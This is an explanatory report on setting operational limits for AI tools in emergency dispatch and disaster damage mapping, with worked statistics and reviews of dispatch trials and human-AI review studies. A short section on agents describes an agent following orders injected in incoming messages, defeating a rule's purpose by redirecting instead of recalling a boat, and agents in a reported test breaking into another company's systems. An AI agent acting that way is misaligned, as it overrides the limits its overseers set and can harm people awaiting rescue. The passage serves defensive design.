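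Old output can be dangerous because it looks the same as new output. Software can remove an expired rank from the screen, but not from a printed list or a photograph of the screen. Every printout should therefore show its expiry time.

A stop rule needs a condition, an action and a person who can carry it out. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A night supervisor lacks authority if they must phone a sleeping manager before switching the model off, and lacks ability if they can't see which requests the model ranked low. The rule should also let the supervisor act on a reasonable suspicion, because proving that the model caused a bad ranking could take days.

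### Why agents need more than written instructions

The ranking model produces a ranked list for people to read. An AI agent with access to the dispatch system could reassign a boat, and an instruction such as "Do not recall a boat without approval" may not stop it.

A language model receives its instructions as text, along with the messages it has to process. If a message from outside contains what looks like an order, the model may follow it. An agent can also obey the wording of an instruction but defeat its purpose. For example, an agent forbidden to recall boats might redirect one instead, which has the same effect on the family waiting for it.

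METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems.

Limits on an agent should be enforced outside the agent. For example, the agent could draft an order in the dispatch system, but the system would accept it only after the incident commander confirmed it on a separate device. The agent must have no access to that device or to an administrator account that would let it change its own permissions. The agency should also restrict the networks the agent can reach and have someone try to get around the restrictions before a disaster.

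A cap limits the damage from actions that the agent may take alone. An agent that notifies off-duty staff might be limited to 50 messages an hour from an approved list. If it went wrong, it could send 50 unnecessary messages before the system blocked it, but it couldn't tell the whole county to evacuate.

### Activation, handover and changes

A person should decide whether to switch the tool on, because the decision requires judging whether the event fits the boundary. In Marsh County, the supervisor checks the gauge, runs the start-up test, and records the time and the version. The supplier can't activate the model remotely, even to help.

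The authorisation ends with the shift, so a tool can't stay on for days because nobody thought to turn it off. Before it lapses, the outgoing supervisor tells the incoming one about any faults, changed limits and requests still waiting for a dispatcher. The incoming supervisor then signs in and reauthorises the model. If nobody does, the centre switches to its fallback. An alarm half an hour before the shift ends would make an accidental switch less likely.

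Staff sometimes need to change a limit during a disaster. It makes sense to require more approval for loosening a limit than for tightening it, because loosening exposes callers to an untested use, while tightening usually creates more work. The record should give the old and new limits, the reason, the time, the names of those who approved the change and when it expires. For example, an entry might show that at 02:40 Kowalski and the emergency manager raised the gauge limit from 9.0 to 9.4 m until 06:00, because 310 people were waiting and the model had passed the start-up test again. Auditors can later compare the entries with the software's log.

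Requiring approval from two people is difficult for the many American agencies with one employee or none. They could arrange in advance for an officer in the next county to give the second approval by phone. If they can't reach anyone, the existing limit should stay in force.

### When an event fits none of the limits

Fixed limits are bound to leave something out. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Disasters are hardly more predictable than traffic. Machine learning adds to the difficulty, since engineers often use it precisely because they can't fully specify the conditions a system will meet, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

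Suppose the river in Marsh County passes 9.0 m and 1,000 requests arrive in an hour. The boundary turns the ranking off when dispatchers need it most. They can read 120 requests, which leaves 880 people waiting in order of arrival. Even a mediocre ranking might save more people than taking requests in that order.

The model's ranking might also do worse than order of arrival. In past floods, "water in the street" may have meant a wet carpet, and the model may have learned to rank it low. In a record flood, the same words could come from a family with twenty minutes to get out. Nobody would know beforehand which effect would be larger.

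Staff may still use AI after an agency switches off an approved tool. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) reports that some participants in Aspen Digital's study described staff who used personal chatbot accounts and, because their organisation's guidance was unclear, were careful to enter only public information. A dispatcher with 880 people waiting might be less careful and paste callers' addresses and medical details into a chatbot that nobody has tested for ranking calls. Two dispatchers could then work from different rankings without knowing it. It is unclear how common such use is, but a strict boundary that ignores it may leave an agency with less control than a looser one would.

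A better boundary would include a reduced mode for events beyond its limits. Above 9.0 m, the software could still transcribe and translate requests and highlight words such as "roof" or "not breathing", while dispatchers ranked the requests. If the queue kept growing, the owner and the emergency manager could allow the software to rank requests for two hours, with the supervisor checking ten random requests every half hour instead of every hour. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people, rather than the AI, to decide when to depart from the boundary.

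The bans on closing requests and sending crews should stay in force. The software is probably least reliable in a flood unlike any in its test data, and staff would be unlikely to notice one request that it had wrongly closed among a thousand.

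## Testing the limits: damage assessment from aerial images

Damage assessment from aerial images is a good example of how tests can provide numbers for a boundary like Marsh County's, because several teams have published how their software performed in real disasters. One team also described output that it had to withhold.

### From a picture to a damage label

After a storm, a drone flies back and forth over a neighbourhood and takes overlapping photographs. Mapping software stitches them into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The software then lays building outlines from an existing dataset over the image to mark where each house should be.

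Next, a model sorts every pixel into a damage class. The software then adds up the results for the pixels inside each building's outline to give the building one label. The model in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) uses a scale from no damage to destroyed. To train it, people looked at pictures of 17,624 buildings from six past disasters and labelled the damage.

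Some errors come from the method rather than the model. If a building outline is misaligned and lies half off the roof, the label is based partly on the lawn. A house built after the outlines were drawn gets no label. If a flood ruins the ground floor but leaves the roof intact, an aerial image may show no damage.

### What happened at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

*Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes how Florida used a damage assessment model after hurricanes Debby and Helene in August and September 2024. As far as the researchers know, emergency managers had never before used such a system on drone images during a disaster. State drone crews chose where to fly for their own reasons, and the researchers ran the model on whatever suitable images they received.

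The model labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing, less than three seconds each, but getting the images to the researchers' computers took about a day each time. The crews in Florida had only satellite and mobile links, and other work took priority over sending images. After one Helene flight, someone carried the map made from the images to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers couldn't run the model until the drone crews had left. The researchers also ran the model in Pennsylvania, on 456 gigabytes of images from a crewed aircraft. Slow downloads caused the delay there.

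Computing made up only about 1% of the wait, so a faster model would have saved almost no time. A computer traveling with the drone crew might have saved most of the day. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar model for roads covered about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer that a crew could bring along.

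After Debby, the researchers shared the results mainly as map files that need specialist software. The emergency operations centre had one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded, and people without that training found the files hard to read. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. A county can discover this kind of problem with little effort by asking a night supervisor to open a sample file.

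The most serious failure was at Dekle Beach, a coastal settlement that Helene hit. The field team reduced the picture map's resolution to send it quickly over a poor connection, so each pixel covered 25.3 cm of ground. At Mayo, another Helene site, each pixel covered 1.65 cm. A roof ten metres wide is about 600 pixels across in the Mayo map but only about 40 in the Dekle Beach map. The researchers judged the Dekle Beach labels invalid and did not pass them on.

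When they later received the full-resolution map and ran the model on it, 82.6% of the labels differed from those for the shrunken map. Correcting the position of 46 building outlines also changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages match 38 and 18 buildings out of 46, so both probably come from one small settlement and could be quite different elsewhere.

Neither percentage measures accuracy, which Manzini and colleagues say they did not study. When two labels for a house differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. At least one of the maps must be wrong in half or more of the disagreements, which means it was wrong about at least 41% of the buildings. That was probably the shrunken map, but the comparison can't prove it. The building study later describes the 39.1% as a loss of performance, which the evidence does not establish.

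The total of 415 buildings also appears to include Dekle Beach, where nobody used the labels. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured the system's effect on the response.

### Turning a bad map into an input limit

Marsh County accepts pictures taken by its two drone models from 50 to 120 metres up. This rule could have let the Dekle Beach map through, because the drone and its height were fine and the problem arose later, when someone shrank the map. The limit should therefore apply to the file the county receives.

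The research team's training and test pictures range from about 1.8 to 12.7 cm per pixel, so the Dekle Beach map was twice as coarse as the coarsest of them. A county could start by rejecting anything outside that range. But a model may perform badly even on the coarsest pictures it learned from, so the county should also test how coarse a picture the model can handle. Staff can take sharp pictures of buildings that inspectors have already visited, lower their resolution in steps and run the model on each version. If the model misses 12 of 100 damaged buildings at 5 cm per pixel, 13 at 10 cm, 21 at 15 cm and 48 at 20 cm, a limit of 10 cm would be sensible.

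The building outlines also need checking. They can be off by different amounts and in different directions within one map, so moving them all together may not fix them. A person can compare 20 outlines from different parts of the map with the roofs below. The new line in the boundary might read: "The software accepts picture maps received at 2 to 10 cm per pixel if at least 19 of 20 checked outlines are on the right roof. It rejects all other maps and alerts the duty officer, who assigns a person to look at the pictures."

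Marsh County accepts only pictures less than 30 minutes old, because its software looks for people on roofs, who may not be there for long. Because of the delays in Florida, all the maps made there would have exceeded that limit. A day-old picture can still be useful for damage assessment, since collapsed houses stay collapsed. The county therefore needs separate age limits for finding people and assessing damage, even if it uses the same drone for both.

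### Accuracy on disasters the model had not seen

The building study measured accuracy on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in the training data: hurricanes Michael and Idalia, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. This is a harder test than the one Dcruz and colleagues gave their system. The best of eight models reached a macro F1 score of 0.554, or 0.524 when the researchers left the outlines uncorrected. Random guessing scored 0.175.

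F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that the software finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A class with a precision of 50% and a recall of 60% has an F1 of about 0.55. Macro F1 is the average over all the damage classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A score of 0.554 means that the model was much better than guessing but still made a lot of mistakes. It is not the share of labels that were right. Before writing a boundary, a county should ask for the recall on damaged buildings, because an average over five classes can hide a very low score on one of them. Marsh County would need further tests anyway, because none of the four disasters was a river flood.

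Accuracy on damaged roads was much worse. The road model the team used in Florida classifies stretches of road as clear, partly affected or totally affected, and it counts roads that nobody can judge as totally affected. On the four unseen disasters, it scored an F1 of 0.912 for clear roads, 0.263 for totally affected ones and 0.005 for partly affected ones. Random guessing scored 0.107 on partly affected roads, so the model was practically useless for finding them.

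After the hurricanes, responders told the researchers that they immediately inspected roads the model had flagged as damaged. They largely ignored the "clear" labels because there were so many. They also minded false alarms much less than misses, which makes sense, since a false alarm only requires them to look at a picture or take a short detour. But if nobody checks the clear labels, a washed-out road may stay marked as clear until a truck reaches it.

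Manzini and colleagues treat the model's usefulness in Florida as strong evidence that it works on new disasters. Conversations with users and a few sample images seem too little to support that, especially given the test scores. The results support a narrower use. The software could flag roads for a person to inspect but not be allowed to mark a road as clear, and the map could leave unflagged roads grey.

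Practitioners may not demand more accurate maps. Thomas Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions that emergency managers in Florida tabletop exercises were open to 50% accuracy if the information came within a day. On a map with only two labels, damaged and undamaged, random guessing would be right half the time. Their answer probably reflects how little they know on the first day more than what they would accept from a particular map. When the researchers trained 91 practitioners to use the building system, the group asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. An agency should assign someone to ask how a model was evaluated.

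### Training a new model for each disaster

Juan Lavista Ferres of Microsoft's AI for Good lab told Fortune (2025) that places, disasters and satellite images differ too much for one model to work in every situation. His lab's answer is HASTE, a web platform where a person labels examples from each new disaster and the software extends those labels to the rest of the area.

*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work at the lab, describes two ways of using the software. An analyst can draw around patches of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background, and train a model on that one scene. A round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. The analyst can instead click on single buildings, and the software rescores the others within seconds. It can start from three labelled buildings, though three are far too few for a reliable map. Both methods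 can work from a picture taken after the disaster alone, which helps when older pictures are out of date or missing.

After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, the lab used the slower method on about 72,000 buildings along the coast. Cloud hid 3,000 of them, and the software flagged 8,400 as damaged, 12% of those it could assess. The lab's report gives no precision or recall for Venezuela. There is even less evidence for Colombia's earthquake in August 2026. Ya Libnan, a news site, relays Microsoft's claim that HASTE's maps informed decisions within an hour. That would be remarkably fast, since a satellite first has to pass over the area, and it wouldn't show that the maps were accurate.

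Robinson and colleagues do report accuracy for several earlier disasters. The last row of the table comes from outside researchers who checked an earlier Microsoft damage map of Türkiye, made with the same general approach.

| Disaster | Who checked the map, and against what | Damaged buildings found (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, US, 2023 | Microsoft, against field inspections | 80% | 86% |
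| Hurricane, Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | Microsoft, against a person's reading of the images | 96% | 82% |
| Hurricane, Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | Microsoft, against a person's reading of the images | 86% | 71% |
| Hurricane, St Elizabeth, Jamaica, 2025 | Microsoft, against a person's reading of the images | 76% | 91% |
| Earthquakes, Türkiye, 2023 | Outside researchers, against ground truth for health facilities | 43% | Not given, but 94% of undamaged facilities had no flag |

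A person reading a satellite picture can miss the same hidden damage as the software, so the Jamaican figures may be too favourable. The result for Türkiye is the most worrying. If 100 of 1,000 buildings were damaged, a map with those error rates would flag 97 buildings, 43 of them correctly, and miss the other 57 damaged buildings. Robinson and colleagues partly blame the errors on rubble that fell outside the building outlines, which the software did not count as damage to the building. Health facilities may differ from other buildings, and the software has changed since 2023.

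When the outside researchers combined the results over an area instead of looking at single buildings, they detected more of the damaged facilities (71%) but also got more false alarms. Maps like these are therefore safer for choosing which district to visit first than for deciding that a particular clinic is fine. An operational boundary can allow the first use and forbid the second. It should also require maps to label buildings "unknown" separately from "undamaged". In Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings, and a map that left them blank could easily have made the town look better off than it was.

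SKAI, which the World Food Programme developed with Google, also relies on people to label examples from each disaster. Bromley, Jauer and Matias, who work for the UN's satellite centre UNOSAT, the UN Secretary-General's office and Google, describe the steps. A general model first highlights areas with likely damage. Analysts then compare images from before and after the disaster and label a sample of buildings. A second model learns from this sample and labels the rest. An analyst reviews and corrects the result before UNOSAT publishes it.

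Bromley and colleagues compared the system with fully manual maps of nine emergencies. On average, it let analysts cover seven times the area and cut the time to a first rough assessment sixfold, to under a day. Obtaining the images can add several days. Accuracy was at least 0.75 when the sample was large and contained enough damaged buildings, but accuracy figures are hard to interpret without the base rate of damage.

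The best SKAI models need at least 500 examples of each class, and a small disaster may not damage that many buildings. If one building in 20 is damaged, an analyst who picked buildings at random would have to look at about 10,000 to find 500 damaged ones. The general model helps by showing the analyst where to look.

HASTE's source code is public, and partner organisations can run the platform with their own analysts, so they must also organise the checking. Only expert UNOSAT analysts can use the SKAI-based system. For a county with one employee, a map that UNOSAT's analysts have already corrected would probably be safer than a platform the county would have to run on its own.

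Neither system gives an agency a finished model to test before the disaster, because people train the model on pictures of the disaster itself. The agency can still test the whole procedure by giving its analysts two hours to map the damage in pictures from a past disaster they don't know, then comparing their map with field inspections. During a real disaster, someone who didn't train the model should check a random sample of the labels before the agency releases the map. HASTE has a report for this check, which also gives an uncertainty range for the total number of damaged buildings.

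### How many damaged buildings a test needs

Suppose a model finds every damaged building in a test. If it actually misses a share *m* of all damaged buildings, the chance of such a perfect result on *n* of them is

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

If a model misses 1% of damaged buildings, the chance that it misses none in a test of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The chance is even lower if its miss rate is higher. A test with no misses among 300 damaged buildings therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For other test sizes with no misses, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of damaged buildings, which gives 3% for 100 buildings and 10% for 30.

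| Miss rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Damaged buildings needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only damaged buildings count toward the 300 needed. If one building in 20 is damaged, inspectors have to visit about 6,000 to find that many, unless they already know where the damage is. The 415 buildings in Florida would probably have been too few to support a 1% claim even if someone had inspected every one.

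The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which they rarely are, because houses in one picture map share the same light, resolution and outline errors. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*, where *k* is the number of buildings per map and *ρ* is how strongly results within a map resemble each other. With ten maps of 30 damaged buildings each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 300 buildings provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and a perfect score supports a miss rate below about 4%. If all 300 come from one flood, they also provide little evidence about the next, so three floods with 100 damaged buildings each make a better test.

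None of the systems described here is likely to pass a test that allows no misses. At Rolling Fork, HASTE's predecessor missed 20% of the damaged buildings. Whether that is acceptable depends on how staff use the software. If it only sets the order in which they look at pictures, they will reach the missed buildings later. But if they never look at unflagged streets, a 20% miss rate could leave hundreds of families without help.

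### From old pictures to live use

A county can test in four stages, each closer to real use than the last. The pass marks below are invented.

| Stage | What Marsh County does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen events | Runs the model on three past river floods that it did not learn from, with field inspections of 300 damaged buildings | No more than 30 misses in total, and no more than 15 in any one flood |
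| Silent running | Runs it on live pictures from the next two floods without showing the output to anyone who makes decisions | Nine in ten picture maps meet the input limits, and results are ready within six hours of the flight |
| Exercise | Has staff use the output for a shift, with a shrunken map and a set of shifted outlines among the files | Staff reject both faulty files, and a supervisor without mapping training can find any address within two minutes |
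| Go or no-go | The owner and the emergency manager compare the results with the pass marks | All marks met, or a narrower permitted use that the results support |

Thirty misses in 300 support a miss rate below about 13% if the misses are independent. The county could accept that rate if staff eventually look at every picture.

Silent running tests parts of the work that laboratory tests on old images can't. A laboratory test of the Florida model would not have shown that images would take a day to arrive or that someone would shrink a map to send it faster. Staff should record when each file arrived, its resolution and whether the model could use it. They should later compare the model's labels with field inspections, because reviewing the same images again would miss any damage they don't show.

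Keeping the output from decision-makers can create an ethical problem. If the person running the test sees what looks like a collapsed care home that nobody has reported, they need to do more than note it. The county should require them to check the picture themselves, report anything life-threatening through the normal channel and record that they did so. This makes the comparison slightly less clean, but that is acceptable.

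Large floods are also rare, so a county might wait years for two. It could instead run the model on a neighbouring county's floods, or feed it old images at the speed and over the connection it would have in a real response. Either would be better than skipping the stage, though neither would reproduce every problem that arises at night with half the network down.

The exercise tests the staff and the software together. A good exercise removes the mapping specialist halfway through, since that is roughly what happened during Debby. It also includes neighbourhoods where the map is convincing but wrong, so the county can see whether anyone notices.

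The owner should write down the pass marks before the first test. Otherwise, a county that has already paid for the software will be tempted to decide that 45 misses are acceptable. Failing a test needn't end the project, because a model that misses too many damaged houses may still be good enough to choose which district a drone should photograph next, as long as the boundary limits it to that task.

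A go decision applies only to the model version and conditions tested. When the supplier changes the model, the county should rerun at least the first stage on the saved pictures, which might take an afternoon. Staff also need to keep checking samples of the output after the tool goes live, because the next flood may differ from those in the tests.

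## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Marsh County's boundary depends on dispatchers and supervisors noticing when the software ranks a request badly. Testing the software alone doesn't show whether they will, so the county also needs to know how often its staff accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without much checking, as when software ranks a caller with a heart attack near the bottom of the queue and the dispatcher agrees. The caller waits just as long if the software ranks the call correctly and the dispatcher wrongly moves it down. Telling staff to be more sceptical would probably reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

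Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations than they reject right ones, which means *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*. The table shows the same reviewer, who corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones, working with three versions of the software.

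| Invented example, 1,000 recommendations | Wrong before review | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor software | 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Good software | 50 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| Very good software | 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |

This reviewer reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. Below that rate, the reviewer adds more errors than they correct. An agency that buys more accurate software without changing its review process could therefore end up with reviewers who make the results worse. Review may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are much more serious than the ones it adds.

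### The Copenhagen emergency-call trial

A dispatcher who recognises that someone's heart has stopped (cardiac arrest) can send an ambulance and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. The software recalculated the chance of a cardiac arrest every second and alerted the dispatcher once that chance passed a threshold.

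The software processed 169,049 of the centre's 226,130 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Its server was too small to handle the rest. The software flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. The dispatcher could see the alert in 2,581 calls, while in the other 2,661 the software recorded the alert without showing it. The researchers then excluded 4,588 calls, mostly because a national registry showed no cardiac arrest, and analysed the remaining 654.

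Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert came about 20 seconds earlier on average. Dispatchers started CPR instructions about equally often, in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without.

The software itself did better than the dispatchers. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

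The trial had little chance of showing a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a 10-percentage-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. Their rate was high because the analysis covered only arrests that the software had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise. The results are compatible with anything from a decline of about 2 points to an improvement of about 7.

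The trial also provides almost no evidence about automation bias. The researchers dropped the false alerts before the main analysis, so it doesn't show whether these led dispatchers to send ambulances they would otherwise have kept back. And because the researchers randomised only flagged calls, the trial doesn't show whether dispatchers became less watchful when no alert appeared.

### Whether ignoring the alerts was reasonable

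Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Under the rule for flood payments, which compares the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm, a dispatcher should still act on an alert if missing a cardiac arrest is more than about 4.6 times as bad as sending a needless ambulance, which it almost certainly is.

However, the 17.8% includes alerts that dispatchers agreed with. Across both groups, 1,519 false alerts concerned calls that had not already received a full cardiac arrest response. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have given those calls a needless full response and recognised 54 more arrests. So when the dispatcher and the software disagreed, the software was right only about once in 29 times.

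On an ordinary day, that still looks worthwhile. It adds about three responses a day in a region of 1.8 million people, or 2.7% more emergency dispatches. In a flood with no free ambulances, each needless response could delay help for someone else, and a dispatcher would have a much stronger reason to rely on their own judgment of the call.

Only 22 of the 54 missed cardiac arrests came with a visible alert. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) suggests that dispatchers may not have acted on those alerts because of poor training, low trust, the many false alerts or the lack of any explanation for an alert, but points out that no empirical study has tested these reasons.

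The protocol may have contributed, because it let dispatchers only ignore an alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. A third option would have been to ask the caller again whether the patient was breathing normally. That takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing even if only one alert in 29 is right.

Some later papers describe the trial too favourably. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) cites the 93.1% and 90.5% as validating the software, without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant. A county that sees these numbers in a sales brochure should look up the trial.

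### Dispatch studies since Copenhagen

By August 2026 there had been only one more randomised trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026). The review covered 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of them developed a model on old records, and none of those 11 tested it on independent data. The review excluded preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed some recent work.

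The second trial gave a more encouraging result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports on two Swedish dispatch centres when at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient to send the ambulance to. The researchers counted the choice as correct if that patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst.

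Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 cases with the software and 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the software nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance. The median time from the start of the comparison to dispatch was 96 seconds with the software and 202 seconds without it.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software selected in 80.9% of cases when they could see its selection, and in 54.0% when they couldn't. Always following the software would have made them correct 72.2% of the time. This implies that when they overruled it, they were correct about 20 percentage points less often than the software would have been. Vital signs don't capture everything that matters, but dispatchers had already excluded cases where distance, or a patient lying in the cold, should determine who gets the ambulance.

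The improvement is uncertain. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. They warn that whether the main result is statistically significant can depend on the random numbers used to fill in missing data. Some dispatchers also appear to have repeated the comparison when the software didn't show them a recommendation. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high and have some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial too.

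Unlike a cardiac arrest alert, the Swedish software helped with a decision the dispatcher already had to make, and following its recommendation took no extra resources, since the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. A score that doesn't bear on a decision may have no effect. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on emergency department software that produced risk scores. The scores were at least as good as clinicians' intuition, with an AUC of 0.84, but they changed the treatment plan of only one patient in 644.

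Results can look much better in studies without a control group. *Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system* reports that after Anyang, China, introduced an AI-supported emergency system, the median response time fell from 9.8 to 6.7 minutes and the share of cardiac arrest patients whose circulation returned rose from 18% to 31%. Other changes in those months may explain part of these improvements, and a before-and-after comparison of the whole system can't show whether anyone caught the software's mistakes.

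### When people and AI do worse together

The Swedish dispatchers did better with the software than without it, but worse than the software would have done alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern on average across 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

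People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

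Human review may work best where staff could do the job well without the software, and worst where an agency buys software because its staff find the task hard. For example, a local dispatcher may be very good at noticing that the software has confused two streets with the same name, but may have little basis for correcting a river forecast.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on working with AI, goes too far in claiming that experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen proved people can't judge when to rely on an algorithm. An experiment can show only that its participants judged this badly on a particular task, and people judged it well on a different task in the bird experiment.

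The same pattern appears with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step.

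One objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice. When participants got explanations from the AI but no correct answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants got both, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

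None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Dispatch centres should still take feedback seriously, because a dispatcher who never hears what happened to a caller can't learn which alerts to trust, even after ten years in the job.

### Time pressure and triage

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they are rushed. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment in which participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The experimenters then gave participants more time when the AI was less confident. Combined with explanations, this made participants less likely to stick to the AI's answer.

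*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which people relied more on AI suggestions if they had had little time to look at the case first. It describes a simulation in which paramedics treating a cardiac patient under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. A reviewer under pressure will therefore probably do better with a specific question, such as "Is the caller's location right?", than with an instruction to "Assess the recommendation critically".

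The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme called In the Moment, which studies when people would hand a difficult decision over to an algorithm entirely. DARPA (2022) planned to collect triage decisions from a person, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm designed to share the priorities of trusted human decision-makers. Triage professionals would then say which of the three they would delegate to, without knowing which was which. According to DARPA (2023), the first phase covered small military units with few resources, and the second would cover mass casualties.

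Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its own algorithms earned higher trust ratings than ordinary ones in the first phase. Kitware also says the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to let people delegate decisions to AI without supervising it.

Asking professionals whom they would trust makes sense when triage has no agreed right answer, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a mistake. They might even notice fewer mistakes by an algorithm that reflects their priorities, since its errors would look reasonable to them. It is also unclear how far this applies to emergency managers, because the dispatch trials involved medical decisions about individual patients, which are very different from evacuation orders.

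### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed software look acceptable. Suppose a county knows that a call-ranking program often misjudges callers with strong accents. The county may buy it anyway if officials can say that a dispatcher reviews every ranking, and the public may feel protected by a safeguard that nobody has tested. Article 14 of the AI Act is open to the same criticism because it sets no minimum share of errors for reviewers to catch.

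Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the software.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system may take the blame for it despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its designers. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

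A dispatcher could end up in a similar position. If a supplier's software ranks a dying caller fortieth and the dispatcher approves the list after eight seconds, the record will show the dispatcher's name but probably not that the manager had left two shifts unfilled.

One reply to Green is that he sets the standard too high. If a county won't let software decide alone for legal or political reasons, it should compare dispatchers who review the software's choices with dispatchers who have no software. On that comparison, AI usually helps. The Swedish dispatchers made better choices with the software even though they often overruled it wrongly.

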